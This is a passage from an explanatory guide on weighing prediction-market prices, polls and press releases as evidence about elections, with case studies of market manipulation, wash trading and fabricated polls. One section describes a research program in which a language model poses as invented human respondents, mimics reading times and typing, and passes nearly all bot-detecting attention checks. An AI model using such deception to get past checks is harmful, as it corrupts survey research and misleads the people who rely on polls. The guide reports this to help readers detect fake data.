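A negative number means buying "no". Since every "yes" needs a matching "no", the purchases must add up to zero, which happens only when the price p equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If two traders have $100 each and put A's chance at 50% and 80%, the price is 65 cents. If the trader who says 80% has $300 instead, the price is 72.5 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that under other plausible attitudes to risk, the price usually stays close to the average belief.

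Charles Manski, also an economist, reached a less reassuring result in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). In his model, traders don't mind risk, and each stakes the same fixed budget on whichever side looks better, however small the advantage. A dollar buys 1/p "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − p) "no" contracts, so the numbers of contracts match only if the share of traders who think the chance is above p equals p. At 62 cents, 62% of traders believe A's chance is above 62%, and a reader can infer nothing more from the price. If those traders all put the chance barely above 62% and the rest think A has no chance, the average belief is about 38%. If those traders are all certain A will win and the rest put the chance barely below 62%, the average is about 86%. In general, the average can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

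Those extremes require unusual sets of beliefs, and few people would stake everything on a one-point advantage. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumptions are probably closer to how people bet. But their result also describes only what bettors believe, and wealthy bettors can be wrong, so the case for trusting a price has to rest on how accurate such prices have been.

Betting prices give more weight to people who bet more money, which answers a common objection to election markets, that traders don't resemble voters. Crane and Strumpf analysed trades from the month before the 2024 election, using data Kalshi supplied. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. Unlike a pollster,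 an exchange doesn't need a representative sample if enough of the money belongs to people trying to make a profit.

Limits on bets can weaken this effect. In 2024, prices on PredictIt, which caps each trader at $850 per contract, were closer to the poll-based forecasts than to prices on the other markets. In PredictIt's 2016 data, traders' positions followed their party registration more closely than positions on Kalshi followed Crane and Strumpf's local measure of partisanship, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

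### Long shots and money tied up until settlement

Very low prices tend to be higher than the outcome's true probability. This pattern, called the favourite–longshot bias, is best known from racetracks. Erik Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) found that bets on American horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the stake on average, while bets on favourites lost about 5.5%. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) found the same pattern on Kalshi, where cheap contracts won less often than buyers needed to break even.

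Some bettors overestimate small chances or enjoy a bet with a huge payout, which can push up the price of unlikely outcomes. On an exchange, others could correct the price by buying "no", but the profit may not be worth the wait. Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance of happening within a year and "yes" trades at 3 cents. A "no" costs 97 cents and returns 99.5 cents on average, a gain of 2.6%. If a savings account pays 4%, a sensible trader chooses the account, and the price of "yes" stays six times too high. Some exchanges pay interest on open positions, which reduces the problem. Over the ten days before the runoff, the lost interest barely matters, since 4% a year comes to about a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

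When a contract that settles next year trades at 3 cents, a model should therefore call the event "very unlikely" rather than report a 3% chance, because the price supports little more than that.

### Thin trading and settlement rules

Few people have a reason to study a contract if they can win only a few hundred dollars on it. Asterisk (2026) gives an example from 2021, when Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 case numbers that drew about $8,000 each. One was a bet on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in late December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled as "yes".

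However, trading volume is an imperfect guide to accuracy. The Asterisk article, whose author runs an AI forecasting company that competes with these markets, examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects the author considered useful. Among the roughly one quarter of contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter contracts showed no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy. A few people betting large sums can produce high volume without adding much information.

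A busy market can still be about a different question from the user's. Kalshi runs markets on the best AI model of the week, which settle according to Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. A user who asks which model is best for checking contracts probably isn't asking which one Arena's users prefer. In July 2025 Polymarket settled on "no" in a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, although several news outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token had voted on the dispute, so the price before settlement partly reflected guesses about how they would vote.

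A betting contract's rules matter most when something unusual happens. Traders bet $327 million on Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court then annulled. The payout on a contract for such an election depends on whether the rules treat an annulled result as a win, a loss or a reason to wait for the next vote.

### How accurate the prices have been

Academic studies of modern election markets began with the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared its prices with 964 polls from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The contracts they studied paid according to a candidate's share of the vote, so the prices could be compared directly with polls. The market was closer to the result than the poll was 74% of the time.

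Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien argued that year that the comparison was unfair. Polls measure how people would vote today, while traders predict the result on election day. Large summer leads usually shrink, and traders can allow for that. When Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls for how leads had changed in earlier campaigns, the polls predicted results better than the market did. They also found that traders betting on who would win expected more change during a campaign than the polls justified.

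Their objection is convincing. Beating raw polls is a low standard, so a market should be compared with a forecasting model built on polls. Crane and Strumpf made this comparison for 2024, averaging daily Brier scores over roughly the last month of the campaign.

| Forecaster | President, national | President, by state | Senate | House districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
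| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.046 | 0.108 | |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| Money bet on Kalshi | $168 million | $47.5 million | $10.1 million | $236,000 |

The national result is weak evidence, despite looking decisive, because it comes from one election scored again each day. The larger markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 57% to 60% on average, and the models put it at 50% or 51%. His victory was only about 1.16 times as probable on the markets' figures as on the models', and a Harris victory would have reversed the ranking. The House column is the most useful part for a browsing model, because it shows a poll-based model beating Kalshi where little money was at stake. Those contracts traded for only six days, so Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that one bad week could explain the result.

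Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, are more critical. They studied over 2,500 political contracts during the last five weeks of the same campaign and found that 93% of PredictIt's contracts predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. These figures don't establish that PredictIt was the best forecaster, because the exchanges listed different contracts, and an exchange that offers many obscure contracts may do worse for that reason alone.

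The findings about prices are harder to dismiss. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the gaps were most common in the final two weeks. If "yes" costs 55 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 42 on another, anyone who buys both pays 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar, ignoring fees. A model that finds such a gap should report a range, since it has no good way to determine which price is right.

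The 2026 midterms were a larger test. By election day, 3 November, traders had bet more than $1.48 billion on the results, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities. Polymarket gave the Democrats a 94.5% chance of winning the House and Kalshi 94%, while FiftyPlusOne, Morris's own model, gave them 98%. For the Senate, the two markets were at about 76%, FiftyPlusOne at 79% and Nate Silver's model at 82%. The Economist's model gave roughly even odds for the Senate. Because the Democrats won both chambers, and these were the only two outcomes, whichever forecaster gave them the highest chances was bound to look the most accurate.

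Comparisons of individual races are more informative, though their results conflict. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, scored forecasts from the day before the election in 415 House districts. Polymarket did better than Silver's model, with a Brier score of 0.0249 against 0.0285. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be luck. The evidence is probably weaker than that figure suggests, because the calculation treats districts as independent and a national swing affects many of them at once. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covered 16 races and reported a score of 0.086 for Good Judgment's own panel of experienced forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. The panel stayed ahead whichever way the undecided Alaska race went.

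The New York Times, which had no forecast of its own in the contest, found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign. Markets did better near election day, when the polls and forecasts had become stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). Morris, who won the contest, agrees in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that markets were ahead on individual races in the last days.

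A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate. That figure means little without a list of the races it covers, because most House seats are safe and easy to call. In 289 of the 415 districts McClure examined, the two forecasters' scores were practically the same.

Markets and polls can also be wrong at the same time. Before Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, polls had David Crowley far behind and Kalshi's traders considered him a long shot, but he won. In South Carolina's Senate race, Polymarket gave the Democrat Annie Andrews a 26% chance and Good Judgment's panel gave her 30%, but she won. A price that agrees with the polls adds little evidence, since traders read the same polls.

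### Whether someone can buy a price

A price that chatbots and television networks repeat is worth manipulating, and candidates have tried to manipulate betting prices for more than a century. The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied New York's betting markets between 1884 and 1940, where politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look like winners. But the favourite still won nearly every presidential election. Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets on the Iowa markets during the 2000 campaign. The bets moved prices, which soon returned to their earlier levels.

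Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) gave some traders in a small laboratory market a reason to push the price up. The other traders adjusted the offers they were willing to accept, and prices remained as accurate as before. In theory, a manipulator may even make prices more accurate, because traders with better information can profit when someone deliberately overpays. But in a later experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter (2013), well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price did mislead people who relied on it.

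Nobody knows what New York's prices would have been without the politicians' bets, and laboratory traders are typically students guessing about abstract quantities. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided both problems with a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. This created a gap of about 10 points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down, and they tracked how much of it remained.

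| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect on prices remained after two months. Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In the first week, markets with above-median trading volume closed 31% of the gap, and the others closed 19%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, closed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though that difference was only weakly significant. Traders who could see a second estimate seem to have relied less on the market price.

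The average market in the experiment had 27 traders, and most used play money, so the result doesn't apply directly to a presidential contract. A follow-up that used a currency redeemable for dollars had broadly similar results. Small price changes may last because they look plausible. If A's price jumps from 62 to 95 cents, traders will look for a reason, but few will question a rise to 67 cents.

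During the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, one trader on Kalshi put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt. Kalshi says the odds moved for only nine seconds, according to *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. The claim suits Kalshi's business and covers a single incident. It is plausible for a heavily traded contract, but it doesn't show how a thinly traded one would respond, and odds that withstand one large bet can still be inaccurate.

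Manipulators can also be hard to distinguish from people with strong opinions. In October 2024 a single trader bet a reported $30 million or more on Trump, and Polymarket's price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Commentators suspected manipulation. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argued after the election that the trader had moved the price towards the truth, and noted a profit of almost $50 million. The profit is consistent with a sincere bet, but one win doesn't show whether the trader was well informed or lucky.

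### Fake volume and inside information

Some traders inflate the volume without moving the price through wash trading, which means buying and selling among their own accounts without taking a real position. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched for this in Polymarket's complete public trading history up to October 2025. They scored each account by how consistently it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the score towards those of the accounts it traded with. This gave high scores to groups of accounts that kept closing positions and traded almost entirely with one another.

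The method flagged nearly 25% of all volume, with rates of 45% in sports and 17% in elections. The weekly share peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and returned to about 20% in October 2025. The researchers suggest that the people behind many accounts were hoping for a future giveaway of Polymarket tokens to active users. Faking activity was cheap because trading was free and the exchange did not check identities.

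These are estimates, because nobody can confirm what each account intended. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a median share of only 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets, but it counted only the simplest patterns, such as an account trading with itself, and calls its figure a lower bound. For a model, an average of 25% would be a modest correction, but the peaks are a bigger concern. In one week of March 2025, the flagged share of election trading reached 95%, so $1 million of apparent activity could have been only $50,000 of real trading.

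Inside information, by contrast, usually makes the price more accurate. The NPR story describes several traders whom the exchanges caught in 2026, including President Trump's teleprompter operator, who profited from knowing the president's prepared remarks, and a special forces soldier who bet on the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If a price jumps with no news to explain it, someone may be trading on inside information or trying to create that impression. A model should report the jump and look for the cause without inventing one.

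Prices can mislead as forecasts when a bettor can decide the outcome. George Santos, a former congressman, bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address. Contracts on what one person will say or do are especially open to this problem. Kalshi bars campaign staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens who tried.

### The exchanges' own posts

A web search can return posts from Kalshi's and Polymarket's popular social media accounts alongside their market prices, but nobody has to stake money on a post. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* reports that Polymarket attributed an invented quotation to Jeff Bezos, who publicly denied it. During a communications blackout that made independent reporting almost impossible, Polymarket also claimed that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran. Kalshi falsely suggested that the United States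 and Denmark were in technical talks about the sale of Greenland, and later deleted the post.

A Kalshi spokesperson told Axios that the company rarely relies on inaccurate sources and that a few mistakes in hundreds of posts are different from making up news for engagement. Polymarket did not respond. Both companies have also given affiliate badges to influencers, some of whom spread false sports news.

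Polymarket's advertising is no better evidence. Techdirt summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of more than 1,100 videos in which paid creators appeared to win bets on the site. In 70% of the videos, nobody had placed a real bet.

Traders set Polymarket's prices and its marketing staff write the posts, so none of this makes the prices wrong. A model should grade the prices and the posts as separate sources. It can use a price from the exchange's data feed as a forecast, but it should check "JUST IN" news from the company as it would a claim by any other interested party. If a post combines the two, such as "BREAKING: A surges to 71% after rival's scandal", the model can look up the price in the feed, but it should also check whether the scandal happened.

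### What to read beside the price

Suppose a model searches for the runoff and finds two contracts, both at 62 cents.

| | First contract | Second contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of the last trade | Four minutes ago | Nine days ago |
| Volume in the past day | $180,000 | None |
| Best offers to buy and sell | 61 and 63 cents | 45 and 79 cents |
| Pays out if | The election office certifies A as winner of the runoff | A is sworn in as mayor by 31 January |

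The first price is a reasonable estimate of A's chance. Traders have had time to react to this morning's court ruling on postal ballots, and anyone who thought the chance was 70% could have bought at 63 cents. A model should record the time with the figure, because the price may change before the user reads the answer. If the 62 cents came from a news article, the relevant time is when the reporter looked it up, which could be well before the article's date.

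Nobody has traded the second contract since before the ruling, and its spread is wide enough to fit almost any view of a close race. Its 62-cent price is the midpoint between two offers that nobody has accepted, so the model should leave it out of the estimate. The settlement rule would be a problem even with heavier trading, because A could win the runoff and still miss the deadline if there's a recount or a lawsuit. Even an accurate price on this contract could therefore be too low for the question the user asked.

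## Polls: what they measure and how to check them

Traders read the polls before they bet, so a model that can evaluate polls can also evaluate much of the information behind a market price. Forecasting an election from a sample's answers requires estimating what the whole electorate thinks, and then how it will vote on election day. A poll's published margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty in the first estimate.

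### Sampling and weighting

In a random sample, everyone in the electorate has a known chance of selection. A pollster might draw 20,000 people at random from the voter register and text them all. Only a small percentage will answer, and they tend to be older and more interested in politics than the rest. Many pollsters save money by using online panels, whose members volunteered to take surveys for small payments.

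Pollsters use weighting, which means counting some answers more than others, to try to correct for the people they missed. Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll about the runoff. Only 200 of them are under 50, but the pollster expects that age group to cast half the votes. Candidate A has 60% support among the younger group and 45% among the older one. In the raw answers, A has 48%. Counting each younger person 2.5 times and each older person 0.625 times raises A's share to 52.5%.

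The result now depends heavily on the answers of 200 people, which makes it less precise. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the poll is about as precise as an unweighted poll of 640 people. The correction also depends on a guess about turnout. If the under-50s cast only 30% of the votes, A's share would be 49.5% with the same answers.

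In 2016 Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* showed how much these choices matter by giving four pollsters the raw answers of 867 likely voters in Florida. Their results ranged from a four-point lead for Hillary Clinton to a one-point lead for Donald Trump.

### The margin of error

If a fraction p of a random sample of n people supports a candidate, the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

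The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure for the population. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. With A on 51% in a sample of 1,000, the margin is 3.1 points. Pollsters usually set p to 0.5, which gives the largest margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The size of the city or country hardly affects it.

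Emerson College Polling (2026) reported a margin of error of plus or minus 3 points for a poll of 1,000 likely voters in California, and the Miami Herald reported one of 5 points for an Emerson poll of 350 likely voters in Los Angeles. Both margins match the formula after rounding. Emerson calls its figure a "credibility interval", a term some pollsters prefer because the formula strictly applies only to random samples.

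The margin on a lead is larger, because a sample with too many of A's supporters usually has too few of the opponent's. If the two candidates have shares a and b, the standard error of the lead is:

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

If a poll of 1,000 people puts candidate A on 51% and the opponent on 48%, the standard error of A's lead is 3.1 points, so the margin of error on the lead is 6.2 points. Even a five-point lead in a poll of this size would fall within that margin. A model that compared the five-point lead with the printed margin of 3.1 points, which applies to each candidate's share, would wrongly conclude that A was clearly ahead.

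### Errors the margin leaves out

Even the larger margin accounts only for chance in who ended up in the sample. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured the total error in 4,221 polls taken in the last three weeks before 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error (root mean square) in a candidate's share was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most printed margins implied.

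They also found that polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, with an average shared error of about 2 points. Different pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups, and they use similar rules to guess who will vote. Averaging many polls removes much of the random error but not the shared error.

Primaries are even harder to poll accurately, because voters can't use party loyalty to choose between candidates. The survey researcher Courtney Kennedy pointed out in PBS's *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this year* that some polls of this year's Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin had 30% or 40% of voters undecided only weeks before the vote. Formulas based on sample size can't account for what those people will do.

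Pollsters also differ in consistent ways, called house effects. One firm's turnout rules may consistently make A's lead three points larger than it is in other firms' polls. If that firm reports A five points ahead, an average firm would report two. Comparing a poll with the same firm's previous one mostly cancels the house effect. The Los Angeles poll in the Miami Herald had Mayor Karen Bass on 30%, up 10 points from the same group's March poll. That is better evidence of a gain than a comparison with another pollster's March figure would be.

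Herding has nearly the opposite effect, making polls agree too closely. Pollsters who fear looking foolish may adjust an unusual result towards everyone else's or never publish it. Nate Silver examined 249 polls of the seven swing states before the 2024 election and found that 78% showed a race within 2.5 points. Even if every state had been exactly tied, sampling error should have left only about 55% that close. Some of the agreement may not be herding, since many pollsters weight their samples by how people voted last time, which also makes results more alike. Either way, ten polls that all show A ahead by one point are weaker evidence than ten independent polls would be.

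The wording of a question can also change the result. Emerson reported that 64% of California voters wanted a governor who would stand up to the Trump administration and 36% wanted one who would work with it. These add up to 100%, so respondents presumably couldn't answer "neither" or "don't know". In the same poll, 28% of the first group were undecided about whom to vote for.

### From a lead to a chance of winning

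To turn a lead into a chance of winning, a model can divide it by a realistic standard error and look up the result in the normal distribution. Doubling the sampling error of 3.1 points, in line with Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' finding, gives a standard error of about 6 points on the lead. For a three-point lead:

chance of winning = Φ(3 ÷ 6) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard errors. The results in the table depend heavily on the assumed error. The 10-point figure for a primary is only illustrative.

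| Lead | Sampling error only (3 points) | Realistic error near a general election (6 points) | Volatile primary (10 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| 3 points | 84% | 69% | 62% |
| 6 points | 98% | 84% | 73% |
| 12 points | over 99.9% | 98% | 88% |

Reading 52% support as a 52% chance of winning is a common mistake. If the opponent has 48%, A leads by four points, and the same calculation gives A about a 75% chance. Starting from even odds, that is a likelihood ratio of 3, the figure in the runoff example. The error grows with the lead. A candidate ahead by 56% to 44% is close to certain to win, but a model that confused support with the chance of winning would describe the race as nearly even.

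An average of ten polls deserves more confidence than one poll, though not ten times as much. If 4 of the 6 points of error are common to all the polls, the rest is about 4.5 points, since the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole. Averaging ten polls reduces the 4.5 points to 1.4 and the total error to about 4.2. A candidate with a three-point lead then has a 76% chance of winning. A model that treated the polls as independent random samples would put the chance at 99.9%.

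David Crowley's upset win in Wisconsin shows that a confident reading of polls and betting odds can be badly wrong. Polls consistently had Francesca Hong ahead by double digits, and on the morning of the vote Polymarket gave Crowley a 3.6% chance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article. Events with a 3.6% chance do sometimes happen, but with so many voters undecided, that estimate was probably too low.

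### Polls that campaigns release

A campaign can mislead people with honest polls by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose the runoff is exactly tied and A's campaign pays for five polls of 600 voters each. On average, the best of the five will show A ahead by nearly 5 points. Silver's rule of thumb is that American campaign polls tilt by about the same amount, four or five points towards the sponsor's candidate. A model could subtract that much from a lead in a campaign's own poll. Campaign pollsters also often ask people how they will vote both before and after reading out descriptions of the candidates. The second figure is usually more flattering to the sponsor's candidate, so a model should look for the first.

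That adjustment only works if the reader knows who paid for the poll. Morris (2026) reports that an investigation by his site FiftyPlusOne found two firms presenting campaign work as non-partisan public surveys. The Public Sentiment Institute also admitted that, in its polls of Florida's primary for governor, it reassigned some respondents who had chosen Jay Collins to James Fishback. Shortly before releasing the polls, the firm had taken roughly $1,500 from Fishback's campaign. Fishback won 10% of the vote, and Collins won about a quarter.

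### Respondents who aren't people

A newer problem for online panels is that AI programs can take surveys while posing as people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The program gives a language model an invented identity, including an age, education level and income, and the model answers in character. The program also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its answers letter by letter with occasional typos.

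Westwood's AI survey-taker passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a panel might pay a person $1.50, so even someone with no interest in politics could profit from faking responses. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the end of the 2024 campaign.

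The study shows what is possible but doesn't measure how many fake respondents are in panels now. Polls that invite people from a voter register are harder to infiltrate because the pollster chooses whom to contact. A model can therefore give somewhat less weight to a poll from a volunteer panel, especially when the lead is small.

Some firms replace survey respondents with language models, a practice known as silicon sampling. Pew Research Center refuses to do this on scientific and ethical grounds. The output is a model's prediction of public opinion, so a browsing model should not count it as a poll.

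### Median Strategies

In August 2026 an unknown group called Median Strategies published three polls online that had no respondents of any kind. One showed Hong leading Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin. Another showed Nevada's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, five points ahead. The third showed Bass leading her challenger, Nithya Raman, by 50% to 39% in the Los Angeles mayoral runoff, a lead of nearly 12 points before rounding.

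Bass shared the Los Angeles poll on X as a sign that she was "gaining momentum". The *California Post* and several local television and radio stations reported it, according to LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor’s campaign* (2026). Spencer Pratt, the Republican who had lost in the June primary, shared the *Post*'s article to mock it, and his post had 38,000 likes by the following Monday. Median's account had 21 followers. The Nevada poll reached a popular X account that collects polls.

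The figures would have survived an arithmetic check. Median claimed to have surveyed 560 voters between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of 4.1 points:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 560) = 0.041

The smaller figures are consistent too. Mancini (2026), in *Poll showing LA Mayor Karen Bass leading Nithya Raman*, reported that 16% of the supposed respondents had voted for Pratt in the primary. NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’* gives the share of those Pratt voters now backing Bass as 85.23%. Both figures would fit if 88 of the 560 had voted for Pratt and 75 of those 88 now backed Bass, since the shares round to 16% and 85.23%. Two decimal places are far too precise for a group that small, but some real pollsters print them as well.

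Patterns across many polls can reveal that a pollster made up the results, but a single poll has too few numbers to show such a pattern. In 2010 three analysts studied the weekly polls that the firm Research 2000 produced for the website Daily Kos. In 776 of 778 pairs of results for men and women, the two percentages were either both odd or both even, which should happen only about half the time.

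The information around the numbers did look wrong. The Los Angeles poll described its methods in one sentence and gave no names. It also claimed that a Republican's voters had moved overwhelmingly to an unpopular Democratic mayor. The *New York Times* kept Median out of its tracker because it excludes polls that don't disclose basic information about who conducted them and how. FiftyPlusOne asked where the voter list came from and which company had collected part of the sample, got no reply, and left the polls out too. Real Clear Politics didn't list them either, according to Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*.

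Noah Goldberg of the *Los Angeles Times* kept asking Median about the poll. On 17 August the group admitted to the newspaper that it had made up the results, and replaced its website with a statement calling the project a "short-term social experiment". Three days later *The Guardian* used domain registrations and other web records to trace the site to Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. He said he had built it alone with the help of AI, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*.

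Bass's campaign said it had reviewed Median's memo and decided the poll was legitimate, partly because several news outlets had reported the poll. But the outlets had no more evidence than the campaign did. A browsing model that counted those reports as confirmation would have made the same error.

Prediction markets moved very little. Peoples and colleagues found no visible reaction to the Wisconsin and Nevada polls. After Bass's post, the Kalshi price of a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes, and roughly 20 Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts in Bass's favour. The Kalshi move corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.09, which is lower than the ratio used for a campaign's press release in the runoff example. A genuine 12-point lead would have justified a much larger move, even in August.

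Kalshi's spokesman cited this as evidence that election markets are "a filter for misinformation." That may be right, but trading on the race was also thin that week, with a typical trade under $10, so perhaps few traders had seen the poll. Many people suspected that Prakash had invented it to profit from the price change. Kalshi found no bets by him on the races he had invented polls for, according to two people who spoke to NPR, whose story Michigan Public carried. Polymarket found no account in his name, though its overseas site lets people trade anonymously.

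Wisconsin voted on 11 August, and Crowley beat Hong by half a percentage point, so Median's fake poll was off by more than 23 points. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* notes that the poll had reinforced a broader view that Hong was the clear favourite. Genuine polls had also been wrong by double digits. A model that checked Median's figure against other polls would have found that they all had Hong ahead too. After the vote, the size of the error alone would not have shown which pollster had invented its data.

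There is no published evidence that chatbots repeated Median's polls. Reports on the case describe the politicians, newsrooms and social media accounts that did, and nobody seems to have tested chatbots while people still believed the polls were real. A chatbot could easily have repeated them, since a search about the Los Angeles race that week could have returned the *California Post*'s article.

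### A fake pollster that answered questions

In August Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, admitted that Median could have got past her if it had given plausible answers. Another fake pollster, Wedgewood Polls, had already got past her. It appeared in June, and the *New York Times*, FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin (Silver's site) included its figures in their averages.

| | Median Strategies | Wedgewood Polls |
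| --- | --- | --- |
| Past record | None | None before June 2026 |
| People behind it | Anonymous | Two names, one with confirmed polling experience |
| Response to aggregators' questions | None | Answers on identities, sampling, weighting and funding |
| Included in major averages | No | Yes, until October |

Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) report in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that Wedgewood, a pollster that confessed to inventing nearly all of its polls, even shared what it said was raw survey data. They began investigating after noticing discrepancies in its numbers, and Wedgewood posted its confession when they asked for comment on 20 October.

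By then the polls had probably done some damage. In late June, Wedgewood had put Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, in single digits. McMorrow said that her fundraising then "dried up" and reporters began calling about her leaving the race (Greenwood, 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*). She dropped out before the primary.

Averaging polls limits the harm from one fake. A fake poll that is 10 points off moves an equally weighted average of ten polls by one point, but it moves an average of two polls by five points. Mayoral races often have two polls or fewer.

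### Checks a model can run

The quickest way to check a poll is to see whether a reputable polling average includes it, which takes one search. This check would have ruled out Median but not Wedgewood. FiftyPlusOne, for example, accepts a poll only if it can verify that a scientific process produced the data and that the organisation is honestly trying to measure opinion. A poll's absence is weaker evidence against it in a local race, where there may be no average.

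Next, the model should find the pollster's own release, because a news story or a screenshot usually leaves out most of what matters. The code of ethics of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States, requires members to disclose their methods. *Reading the 2026 Polls* (Traugott, 2026) lists what a reader should be able to find: the sponsor, the population, the sample's design and size, the weighting, the interview method and dates, and the full questionnaire. Plenty of real pollsters disclose very little, so a missing item doesn't prove fraud. AAPOR (2026) advises particular caution when a result is new or unexpected.

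Once a model has the poll's release, it can check the details against the user's question. A poll of all adults is a poor guide to a runoff in which a third of them will vote. Interviews that ended before this morning's court ruling can't reflect it, even if the newspaper published the poll this afternoon. The sponsor may be a candidate, or a harmless-sounding group that supports one, and the model can find out by lateral reading. If the release gives only a subgroup's result, such as candidate A's support among women, the model should recalculate the margin of error from the size of the subgroup.

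The pollster's record takes longer to check but is more useful. If a firm has polled ten elections, anyone can compare its results with the votes. A fake pollster who started in June has no such record, but neither does an honest new firm. In the LAist article, Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, advises calling the pollster when in doubt, but a model that only reads pages can't do that.

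A model can instead reduce the weight of a poll it can't verify. Suppose the race starts at even odds, and a fabricated poll is as likely to favour one candidate as the other. If f is the chance that the poll is fake, then:

chance of winning = (1 − f) × chance if the poll is real + f × 50%

If a poll showing a 12-point lead near the election is genuine, the leader has about a 98% chance of winning. That falls to 93% if there is a 10% chance the poll was fabricated, and to 74% if there is a 50% chance. For a three-point lead, a 50% chance of fabrication only lowers the chance of winning from 69% to 60%. The checks therefore matter most when an unknown pollster reports a very large lead, which is also the kind of poll people are most likely to share.

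## Press releases and verified reporting: what checking adds

A campaign that publishes its own poll usually announces it in a press release, and a search may return only the release. As in the runoff example, a genuine release is good evidence of what the campaign claims but very weak evidence of who is winning. Some other releases deserve much more trust.

### When an organisation's word is enough

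How much a press release proves depends on who controls the fact it reports. When A's campaign announces a new spokesman, the announcement more or less makes it true, because the campaign decides who speaks for it. When the campaign announces a record month of donations, it is reporting a figure that outsiders may not have seen. When it announces that undecided voters are turning to A, it is guessing about other people and has an obvious reason to guess in A's favor.

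Admissions are stronger evidence because an unreliable source with a motive to say "yes" rarely says "no", as in Bovens and Hartmann's formula. Suppose a company announces that thieves have copied the records of 10,000 customers. It had good reason to keep quiet, so a model can treat the theft as very likely. But the company also has a motive to give the smallest number it can defend, so the announcement is strong evidence that the thieves copied the records of at least 10,000 customers, but weak evidence that they copied no more.

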